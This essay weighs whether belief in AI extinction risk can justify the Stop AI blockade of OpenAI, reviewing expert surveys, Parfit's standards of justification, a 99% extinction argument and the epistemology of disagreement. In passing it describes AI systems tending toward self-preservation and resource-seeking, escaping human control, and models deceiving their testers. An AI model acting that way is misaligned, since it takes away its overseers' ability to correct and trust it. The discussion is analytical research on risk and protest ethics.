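# When Is a Disputed Belief About AI Catastrophe Good Enough to Break the Law On?

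## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Stop AI is a small activist group in the San Francisco Bay Area. It wants the government to shut down work on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". On February 22, 2025, members of the group chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters shut and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911. Police officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. The protesters refused, and the officers cited them. In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn.

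They did it because they think AI may soon kill everyone. According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, Kaufmyn, who taught computer science for more than 40 years, spoke of "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years" and asked the public to imagine what they would do if they believed that. Anyone who believed it would have strong reason to do something, but the belief alone may not be enough to justify breaking the law. People who study AI disagree widely about the risk, and a sincere belief can still be badly founded. So what must be true of a disputed belief about catastrophe, and of how a person came to hold it, before it can justify breaking the law? Philosophers call such a requirement an epistemic condition.

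### Civil disobedience, credence and extinction estimates

The best-known definition of civil disobedience comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, in a text reprinted as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*: "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually done to change the law or government policy. Later philosophers have found parts of this too strict. Candice Delmas and Kimberley Brownlee, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, describe long-running disputes over whether the act must be open and whether it may include damage to property. A looser definition that avoids most of these disputes is a deliberate, principled breach of law, usually public and nonviolent, meant to protest or change a law, policy or practice.

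The blockade mostly fits the definition of civil disobedience. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, called it an "act of civil disobedience" through a bullhorn at the time. It was indirect disobedience, meaning that the protesters did not object to the law they broke. They trespassed to oppose something else, as anti-war protesters do when they sit down in government buildings. But Rawls describes civil disobedience as a way of addressing the majority, close to public speech, and Kirchner also told the crowd that the group would try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI. That is obstruction as well as speech, and theorists disagree about whether civil disobedience may coerce people or only persuade them.

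A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A person who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. An extinction estimate is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster; people in the field often call it P(doom). Stop AI's members like to cite Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who has spoken of a 20% chance that AI could "wipe us out", which is an extinction estimate of 0.2. Someone who shares that estimate expects humanity to survive, with a credence of 0.8, but may still find the risk intolerable.

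These estimates are hard to compare unless they come with a date. A person could put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2 over the century and close to zero over the next three years. Kaufmyn gave a date but no number, and "credible" could mean almost any probability from one in a thousand up.

### Three standards for judging an act

On a hot day in July 2016, police in Keene, New Hampshire, received several calls about an infant left in a car outside a Walmart. The infant was actually a silicone doll. It lay still in a real infant car seat under a light blanket, as CBS News reported in *Doll Mistaken For Baby In Hot Car Prompts Police Rescue*. Lieutenant Jason Short broke the window with his baton and noticed that something was off only when he began to breathe into the doll's mouth, according to KTVU's *Lifelike doll in hot car prompts police to smash window* (2016).

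Was he right to break the window? The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that questions like this have more than one answer, because people use words such as "wrong" in several senses. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* contains Parfit's definitions, and they carry over from "wrong" to "justified":

- An act has fact-relative justification if it would be right for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts.
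- It has belief-relative justification if it would be right supposing the agent's own beliefs about those facts were true.
- It has evidence-relative justification if it would be right supposing the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true.

Short's act fails the first standard, because there was no child and he only broke a window, but it passes the other two. In 6abc's *Doll mistaken for baby in hot car*, Short says "I would never do anything different". That is sensible, because when a scene looks like that, there is usually a baby in the car.

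Short believed what the evidence suggested, so the Keene case does not separate belief from evidence. In a modified version, a passer-by watches the owner strap the doll into the seat, hears her explain what it is, and decides she is lying. He sincerely thinks a child is dying, so he breaks the window. His act has belief-relative justification but no evidence-relative justification, and the owner would have a complaint against him that she hardly has against Short.

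With "Imagine if you believed that", Kaufmyn asks the listener to take the belief as given and judge the act on that basis, which is an appeal to the belief-relative standard. By that standard, the passer-by is as justified as the policeman. The fact-relative standard can't help anyone decide what to do about AI, because nobody will know the relevant facts until the catastrophe has happened or the danger has clearly passed. A protester who wants to claim more than sincerity therefore has to meet the evidence-relative standard.

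That standard leaves open whose evidence counts. The philosophers writing in the magazine distinguish the evidence available from the evidence available to the agent. With AI the gap may be wide, because engineers inside a company have watched systems that a protester has never seen. A reasonable reading counts what the protester knew and what she could have found out with moderate effort. It would be unfair to hold her to evidence that a company keeps secret, but counting only what she happens to have read would be too lenient. Bryan (2023), in *The Epistemic Dimensions of Civil Disobedience*, argues that dissenters have a duty to check their facts before they act.

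### Justification and excuse

Criminal lawyers distinguish justification from excuse, a distinction easily confused with Parfit's. According to the legal encyclopedia entry *Justification*, someone who claims a justification maintains that the act was right, while someone who claims an excuse, such as insanity, concedes that the act was wrong but denies responsibility for it.

Legal theorists disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake justifies an act or only excuses it. Those who think justification depends on the facts have to say that Short did the wrong thing but has an excellent excuse, while those who think it depends on the evidence can say that he did the right thing and was unlucky. The passer-by who ignored the owner has at best an excuse, unless justification is belief-relative. On that standard, no sincere person could ever break a window wrongly through a mistake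 of fact.

Sincere conviction can help excuse breaking the law. In an *Expert Report* for the trial of two Canadian climate activists, Brownlee (2023) outlines a defence for nonviolent protesters based on the demands of deep conviction, and classes it as an excuse. She treats justification separately and makes it conditional on a just cause, the failure of reasonable legal alternatives, and methods no more severe than the crisis calls for.

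In a public notice about a trial over its 2024 blockades, Stop AI claimed a justification rather than an excuse, writing that "our actions were justified because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". At the chained door, Kirchner invited everyone who objected to OpenAI's work to join in. An excuse could not support that invitation, because an excuse concedes that the act was wrong and applies only to the person who has it.

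### The second belief

Even if the protesters are right that catastrophe is likely, they should chain a door only if doing so would make catastrophe less likely, which is a separate factual claim.

A little arithmetic makes the gap plain. Let *p*₀ be the probability of catastrophe if the protesters stay at home, *p*₁ the probability if they go ahead, and *L* the size of the loss. The expected benefit of the protest is

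(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

We can use an extinction estimate to judge *p*₀ and the most any protest could achieve, but not how much a protest would reduce the risk. Suppose one person puts the risk at 0.99 and thinks that blockades will leave it there. Another puts it at 0.02 and thinks that a campaign of blockades would lower it to 0.019. The second person is far more optimistic about AI but has a much better reason to join a blockade, because they expect the campaign to reduce the risk.

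Because *L* is so large, even a tiny change in the risk matters, and *L* counts against a protest if *p*₁ is higher than *p*₀. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by one in a billion would save eight lives in expectation, which seems worth some inconvenience to OpenAI. But nobody can tell a reduction that small from an equal increase. A blockade might draw voters' attention to the danger, or it might persuade them that the people worried about AI are cranks.

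In a press release for an earlier blockade, Stop AI claimed that a few people who kept blocking the doors of AI companies and their data centers could "very easily" put an end to work on AGI. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* reproduces the release with comments from an organiser, who expected a good deal less. The organiser thought barricades would be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and would raise public attention, but that stopping AI would then take many communities working to restrict its data, uses and hardware. Only this modest estimate is plausible for the blockade of February 2025, which took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed and there was little work to stop. If it lowered the risk, it did so through publicity, and Guido Reichstadter, another co-founder, has defended the group's blockades on the ground that they "have gotten attention around the world".

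Publicity reduces the danger only if it creates public pressure, the pressure changes policy, and the policy works. Critics can therefore cite expert disagreement against either of the activist's beliefs, but the relevant experts are different for each. Computer scientists who doubt that AI will escape control dispute *p*₀. A political scientist might accept the activists' extinction estimate and still think that blockades alienate the public.

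Protest can arguably be justified even if it doesn't work. People sometimes break the law to bear witness, and Brownlee writes that her requirement of restrained methods does not demand success. That is a respectable position, but Reichstadter defended his protest as prevention. Before he locked the chain, he claimed a right to act in order to "stop an imminent threat to our lives". That defense requires some reason to think the protest would help stop the threat.

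There is arguably a third belief, that lawful methods will not be enough. Brownlee's test is whether the crisis will outpace them, as a fire can destroy a house before someone throwing single buckets of water puts it out. Elections and legislation look hopelessly slow if AI could cause extinction within three years, but not if the danger is forty years off. So an activist's timeline supports both the claim that the danger is urgent and the claim that voting and lobbying are futile, and an error in the timeline weakens both.

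### Why Rawls offers little help with forecasts

The liberal theory of civil disobedience that philosophers developed in the 1960s and 1970s barely addresses these questions. Rawls requires dissenters to act on their "sincere and considered opinion" that society is violating the terms of fair cooperation. Bryan reads this as a requirement of good faith, which excludes only opportunists. Rawls also accepts that a citizen who disobeys after due consideration acts conscientiously, "though he may be mistaken". He hints at a stricter standard when he likens the dissenter to a scientist, who must assess hypotheses by publicly recognised principles. But the principles he wants dissenters to apply are principles of justice, and he sets no test for how good the evidence behind a factual claim has to be.

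Rawls had little need for a test of a dissenter's factual beliefs, because he had already excluded most cases in which one would matter. He would normally limit civil disobedience to "substantial and clear injustice", such as denying a minority the vote, and he observes that such wrongs "may be obvious to all". He leaves disputes about economic policy to ordinary politics, since they depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs", on statistics and on "plain hunch". An extinction estimate depends on much the same things, so Rawls's conditions, applied strictly, would probably confine Stop AI to lawful protest. However, Jubb (2019) points out in *Disaggregating Political Authority* that Rawls meant these conditions only for nearly just societies, and argues that most contemporary societies fall well short of that. Rawls gives no alternative test of a dissenter's factual beliefs for societies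 that fall short.

His standard cases hardly needed one. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, the injustice was written into a city ordinance, and every Black passenger had first-hand knowledge of it. Bryan argues that such experience can be all the evidence a dissenter needs. For example, someone the police have violently attacked does not have to consult an expert before protesting about it. Dissenters who fear that AI will wipe people out have no such experience to rely on.

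The dispute over AI also differs from the one over segregation in what people disagree about. Segregationists and their opponents agreed about who had to give up a seat on the bus, but disagreed about whether that was just. The two sides of the AI dispute largely share the relevant values and disagree about what will happen. OpenAI says that it is developing AGI so that it "benefits all of humanity", and hardly anyone on either side defends extinction. Rawls's dissenter appeals to the majority's sense of justice, but a blockade that makes this appeal won't persuade a bystander who cares about justice and thinks extinction is unlikely, unless it also changes her estimate of the risk.

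An activist can reply that the injustice is already happening. Reichstadter accuses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of "consciously endangering the existence of humanity", and endangering people wrongs them now. A driver who speeds through a red light wrongs the people on the crossing even if he misses them. The reply has some force, and it makes the AI case look more like the ones Rawls had in mind. But all driving puts other people at some risk, and the speeding driver acts wrongly because he creates so much risk for so little reason. People dispute the size of the risk from AI, and no victim can testify to it. Anyone judging whether the activists' estimate is reasonable has to start with the people who study the technology.

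## What AI experts say about extinction: the surveys and the 2023 statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, as well as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Less than two years later, Stop AI protesters chained OpenAI's door shut. They could fairly point out that Altman had already signed a statement close to their premise.

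Signing the 2023 statement commits a person to thinking that AI could cause extinction and that the chance is large enough to deserve serious public effort. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5 can sign, and so can someone who puts it at 0.01, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Signatories don't have to agree about dates or about what to do, because "mitigating" could mean safety research, licensing, a treaty or a ban. Altman could consistently sign and go on building AGI if he thought a careful company should get there first, and Guido Reichstadter, who locked the chain, could consistently have signed the same sentence.

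The organisers left these things out on purpose. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that a short text could unite experts who might disagree on specifics. It puts the number of signatories at more than 350. The organisers' preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to make this easier, and they succeeded. But the list doesn't show what share of the experts who read the sentence agreed to sign it, because nobody recorded how many declined. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, does mention that executives from Microsoft and Google signed and that none from Meta did.

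Two later statements go further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatories. This statement does name a policy, and it puts the burden of proof on developers, so people can sign it without holding any particular estimate of extinction risk. Hinton and Bengio signed again. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the actor Stephen Fry also signed, which is evidence of the statement's political breadth more than of anything about AI.

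The 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) know the technology much better. They are employees of frontier AI companies, and they include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. In July 2026 they warned of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems it produces. They asked only that the US government support international work on the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, so that the option exists.

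Signing any of the three is consistent with thinking that chaining doors is a terrible idea, and with putting the chance of extinction at 2%.

### What the surveys found

Surveys do ask for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They answered under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

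| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Extinction would mean ten times as many deaths as the threshold in that question, so the same experts would presumably give it a lower probability. The comparison is not exact, because a permanent loss of human control that killed nobody would count towards an extinction estimate but not towards these figures.

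Wynd Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. The nearest figure in the table is the 1% chance, under rapid progress, of more than 800 million deaths by 2030. That is an appalling risk, and "credible" seems a fair word for it. But someone who thinks AI will *probably* kill everyone by then is claiming a worse outcome with at least fifty times the probability.

Other surveys report much higher probabilities, often because they define disaster differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. On average, the experts saw a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody took further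 precautions. They put 18 of the 24 listed risks above 10%. However, the survey counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. A campaigner could truthfully say that experts see a one in five chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and still mislead most listeners about what the experts claimed.

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One version of its question concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority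 gave very large numbers. Both figures are now three years old, a long time in this field.

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament even earlier, in 2022. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and debate, with incentives to be accurate. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

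The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two camps and had them examine each other's reasons at length. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved much towards the other. The concerned group's estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. They were much closer on the chance of AI causing severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. So a good part of their dispute was about how soon the harm might come, and an activist's claim of urgency depends on that.

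Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests another source of disagreement. Field found that the experts fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would all tend to seek self-preservation and resources. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Activists may conclude that the sceptics haven't studied the arguments, but it could also be that people who already find the arguments persuasive are more likely to learn the terms, in which case their familiarity is not evidence that the arguments are right.

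Survey medians don't show the range of individual views, and some people at the leading companies are very worried. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over the danger, Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports this and two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said roughly 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and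 Bengio, thinks the probability of extinction is effectively zero.

### Who answers, and how the question is put

People are bad at putting numbers on remote possibilities, and small changes in a question can change their answers enormously. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% under one phrasing and one in 15 million under another. AI researchers are more numerate than the public, but phrasing probably affects their answers too.

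AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* about the 2023 survey that it asked four different questions about extinction or something like it, and that three produced a median of 5% and the other 10%. This rules out a fluke of one wording, but 5% could still be the number people give when they think something is unlikely but can't rule it out.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as having privileged access to the future and conceals how uncertain and varied their opinions are. So in the summer of 2024 they asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 researchers who wrote something, about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs were each named much more often. In response to a separate question, 87% said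 AI's benefits were at least as great as its risks.

This 3% is a share of people, while the 5% from AI Impacts is a probability, so the two figures can't be compared directly. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and AI-assisted fraud is a certainty may well name fraud as the main worry. But the responses to the open question do undermine any suggestion that the typical AI researcher in 2024 was preoccupied with extinction.

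Both surveys also had low response rates. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly one in seven took part. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, which seems to count everyone who started the questionnaire. Their final dataset of 4,260 is about 4% of the people emailed. Nobody knows which way this biases the results. People who worry about extinction may be more likely to answer, while people who find the subject silly may delete the email or answer to say so.

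Estimates are much higher in groups plainly selected for their interest in the subject. The audience at a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk gave a median estimate of 50% before the discussion began. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk gave a median of 25%. Even the tournament's experts were unusual, since 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has done much to promote concern about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The worried people may still be right, as people go to such events because they have thought about the problem, some of them very hard. But an activist who gets their sense of expert opinion from groups like these will greatly overestimate how many experts agree with them.

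### Forecasting records

Nobody can earn trust in their extinction forecasts the way weather forecasters do, by being right repeatedly. If extinction happens, no one will be left to check the forecasts. If it doesn't, a person who gave it a 10% chance can reply that they thought it was 90% likely not to happen.

The nearest substitute is the record of forecasts about AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but what they promised within six months was a good guide to what would happen within six to 18. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, however, found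 that the median prediction for the end of 2025 was close on most of the benchmarks it covers. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecasters guessed 20 points too low. The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI's covers only forecasts for 2025.

Activists can cite Todd's results in their favor. The superforecasters gave the lowest extinction estimates, and their predictions of how fast AI would improve turned out to be among the least accurate. If they gave low estimates because they expected slow progress, those estimates now deserve less weight. But they could be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that AI is unlikely to want everyone dead, or that eight billion people are hard to kill.

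The 2026 panel helps to separate these questions, because it asked experts to suppose that progress is rapid. A reader convinced by Todd can ignore the slow column of the table, which raises the median expert's figure for 2100 from 2% to 10%. That is a frightening number, but still well short of "probably". To reach "probably", an activist has to argue that the experts have also misjudged how dangerous fast progress would be. They may have, but a record of underestimating capabilities is only weak evidence of it, since AI has become much more capable than most people expected and the catastrophe has not yet occurred.

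### Is there an IPCC for AI?

A climate protester who wants to show that her beliefs are respectable can cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body whose summaries governments approve line by line. The rough counterparts for AI are surveys of experts and the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the second edition of an assessment that Bengio chairs, with a large team of researchers and an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries but not this report's text, so they have not committed themselves to its findings. The report covers subjects from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. It treats this as a serious possibility, notes that experts disagree about its likelihood,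 and gives no probability.

The other counterpart is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members are meant to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy, which is close to the IPCC's remit. But the IPCC's authority comes largely from decades of temperature records and physical models that can be checked against them. Until similar evidence exists for loss of control over AI, a panel can honestly report that experts disagree, and a protester can cite its report only as evidence of that disagreement.

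A panel could still settle smaller questions, such as whether current models deceive the people testing them, which researchers can measure. The public would learn more from agreement on a dozen such questions than from another survey's median estimate of extinction risk.

### What a protester can take from the experts

Critics of the surveys argue that knowing how to train a neural network doesn't qualify anyone to forecast human extinction, any more than knowing how to build a car engine qualifies someone to forecast traffic deaths in 2100. There are no past cases to learn from and no accepted theory to calculate with. On this view, the surveys collect uninformed opinions, and averaging a few thousand of them doesn't produce knowledge. Saeri and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

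The usual reply is that ignorance doesn't support the low numbers either. If the people who build these systems can't say whether the chance of disaster is 0.1% or 20%, nobody is entitled to proceed as if it were zero, and it seems reasonable to ask the builders for evidence of safety first. This is a good reply, and roughly the reasoning of the 2025 statement, but it supports regulation much better than it supports a confident forecast. An activist who accepts that nobody knows the odds can no longer claim that catastrophe is likely.

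Some AI company employees may know more than they can publish. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on November 24, 2026, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders consider the problem fixable, while others want training to stop. Their accounts are better evidence than survey answers because at least some of these people have watched the models misbehave in tests. However, the sources are anonymous, and a model can be too dangerous to release for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as its ability to break into banks' computer systems.

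It also came after protesters chained OpenAI's door in February 2025. A careful protester could then have found the 2023 statement, the AI Impacts survey and the tournament, but not the employees' request of July 2026, the resignation at Anthropic or the Axios report. Someone who blocks the same door today has a stronger case than Kaufmyn had, but under the evidence-relative standard, evidence that has come out since she acted can't strengthen hers.

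The earlier evidence already showed that her fear was not eccentric. A prosecutor who called it a delusion would have had to say the same of the fears of Hinton, Bengio and, on paper, Altman. Opinion has since moved towards hers. In September, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reported that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for American leadership in AI. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) described a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

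But favouring a slowdown does not mean endorsing blockades, and most of the experts surveyed do not believe that catastrophe is likely. An activist who does believe it cannot appeal to the experts as a group and has to explain why the worried minority is right.

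## Stop AI's claim of a 99 percent risk, and what expert disagreement does to it

In October 2024, a week before a planned sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's offices, Stop AI tried to explain why it thought the experts were too optimistic. Its press release for the sit-in put the probability that AGI would cause human extinction above 99%. Remmelt, the organiser who expected barricades to be only a nuisance to OpenAI, added a longer argument in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. He also coordinates research on stopping and pausing AI at the AI Safety Camp programme.

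The group also claimed in the release that polled experts had put the risk at 14–30%. Remmelt was unhappy with this. The 14% was the mean from the AI Impacts survey, whose median was 5%, and the 30% came from a smaller survey that he thought had a serious self-selection problem. A colleague had told him that AI researchers understate the risk because they don't want to believe their profession will end the world. He replied that they could just as well be overstating it, because people in their field have been promising powerful AI since 1956. He called asking people for their P(doom) "a lousy epistemic process" and preferred to examine their reasoning.

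That is a fair complaint about polls, although Stop AI has continued to cite experts when they support its case. In January 2026, its pinned social media post cited experts and company heads who "openly admit" that superintelligence could end all human life. Someone can trust experts about whether a disaster is possible and distrust them about how likely it is without contradicting themselves, but they then need their own argument for the probability.

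### The argument for 99%

The argument in the release was short: nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI won't eventually want something that leads to our extinction. Remmelt called this "a reasoning leap", and it is. Nobody can prove that the next new virus won't kill everyone either, and that doesn't make the probability 99%. His own version has more steps:

1. Nobody can show by experiment that AGI will stay safe, because it doesn't exist yet. Nobody can show it by mathematics, because no model captures how machinery that modifies itself will affect the world over time.
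2. Complex machinery fails now and then. If AGI lasts long enough, and lethal failures remain possible throughout, the chance of extinction climbs towards certainty.
3. AGI can't control itself well enough to prevent this, because a control system can correct only the effects it can detect and model.
4. Making and maintaining hardware takes conditions that kill people, such as extreme temperatures. Components that help bring about those conditions get copied more, so the whole population of machinery drifts towards them.
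5. This happens whatever goals AGI starts with, because selection among the parts gradually bends the goals of the whole.

The second step does much of the work in getting to 99%. Suppose that in every year AGI exists there is an independent chance *h* of a failure that kills everyone. The probability of extinction within *n* years is then

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If *h* is 1%, the cumulative risk passes 99% after about 460 years but is only 3% after three years. If *h* is 0.1%, reaching 99% takes about 4,600 years. So a person can accept this step and still think that extinction in the next few years is very unlikely. Remmelt wrote that "AGI in a year" made no sense to him. His argument gives little support to Wynd Kaufmyn's separate claim of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years.

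The total also depends on *h* staying constant. If *h* starts at 1% and halves every year, as people and machines get better at preventing failures, the probability of extinction never reaches 2%, however long AGI lasts.

Several commenters objected at this point. One observed that failures in a semiconductor factory don't build up to the point of killing everyone inside, because people and automated systems notice and correct them. Another argued that a capable AI would look for ways to make itself more reliable, and could split into several agents so that the others could contain any one that went wrong. On this view, most of the danger would fall in a short period after AI first became powerful enough to kill everyone. Remmelt replied that parts of one network wouldn't fail independently, since one could hijack another, and that no system can correct what it can't detect. But his argument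 requires lethal failures to stay likely enough, for long enough, to add up to 99%, and the occasional undetected failure doesn't establish that.

A commenter also challenged the claim about selection, pointing out that respected scientists have been getting evolutionary arguments wrong since Malthus, and that people can use design and institutions to change which systems get copied. These objections may not defeat the argument, but they make the 99% figure hard to defend.

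Other commenters distrusted the source. Remmelt had drawn on the work of a researcher he collaborates with, and one commenter quoted Paul Christiano, who had read some of it and thought scientists would probably consider it "crankery". Remmelt answered that Christiano had misread a conclusion and dismissed the rest, and that a bad feeling about an author doesn't show whether an argument is sound. He conceded that someone with no time to check might reasonably rely on a general suspicion of such claims. On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers voted the post down to a score of −13.

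Stop AI is not alone in claiming near-certainty. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) reports that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees an "at least 95%" probability of extinction if current trends continue. So a reader who rejects Remmelt's argument has not yet answered everyone who gives a similar estimate.

### Splitting the difference

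What should someone with an argument for a 99% risk do when they know that many informed people put it near 5%? Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler version of this question, in which the people who disagree are epistemic peers. Feldman, in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, defines peers as people who are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning powers and background information.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who always split the restaurant bill in their heads. When they have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often. Tonight one calculates that they owe $43 each and the other calculates $45, and neither has had more wine than usual. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. His verdict fits conciliationism, the view that you should move your credence towards that of a peer who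 disagrees with you. The strictest form, the equal weight view, gives a peer's opinion the same weight as your own.

The philosopher Adam Elga defends equal weight with an example about horse races. You and a friend judge a long series of races without ever learning the results. Suppose you are justified in being 70% confident that you are right whenever you disagree. After enough disagreements, you could conclude that you are the better judge, even though you have only checked your friend's answers against your own. Elga reasonably finds that absurd.

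On the steadfast view, by contrast, you may keep your credence if your reasoning was in fact sound. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) shows the appeal of this view with an example of two people who follow the equal weight view. Their evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but both misread it, and one arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They compare notes and settle on the average, 0.8. If only their opinions counted, 0.8 would now be the reasonable credence for them, however badly each had reasoned.

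Yet Kelly doesn't think that being right entitles you to ignore everyone else. He describes a mathematician who correctly proves a famous conjecture alone in her study. She shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, and each studies it carefully and declares it unsound. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain, because people who reason badly can feel just as sure as people who reason well. He concludes that the original evidence and other people's opinions both count, and that as the number of peers grows, their opinions can swamp the evidence. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* responds to Kelly by defending a view closer to equal weight.

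Conciliationists have an awkward problem too, since many good philosophers reject conciliationism. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Christensen admitted he suspected he was "a bit more confident" in the view than it allows.

We can assess Stop AI's claim before philosophers settle this question. Remmelt compares his critics to the computer scientists who resisted the CAP theorem, a result about the limits of distributed databases, until they had to accept it. But he says he has never claimed to have a mathematical proof. His position is therefore weaker than that of Kelly's mathematician, who has to lower her confidence even though her proof is correct.

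### Who counts as a peer

Unlike the friends in the restaurant, AI experts and Stop AI's members have no record of checked answers to compare, so it is hard to show that the experts are as reliable as the protesters, let alone more reliable. A protester can also argue that people who build AI for a living would rather not believe it is lethal.

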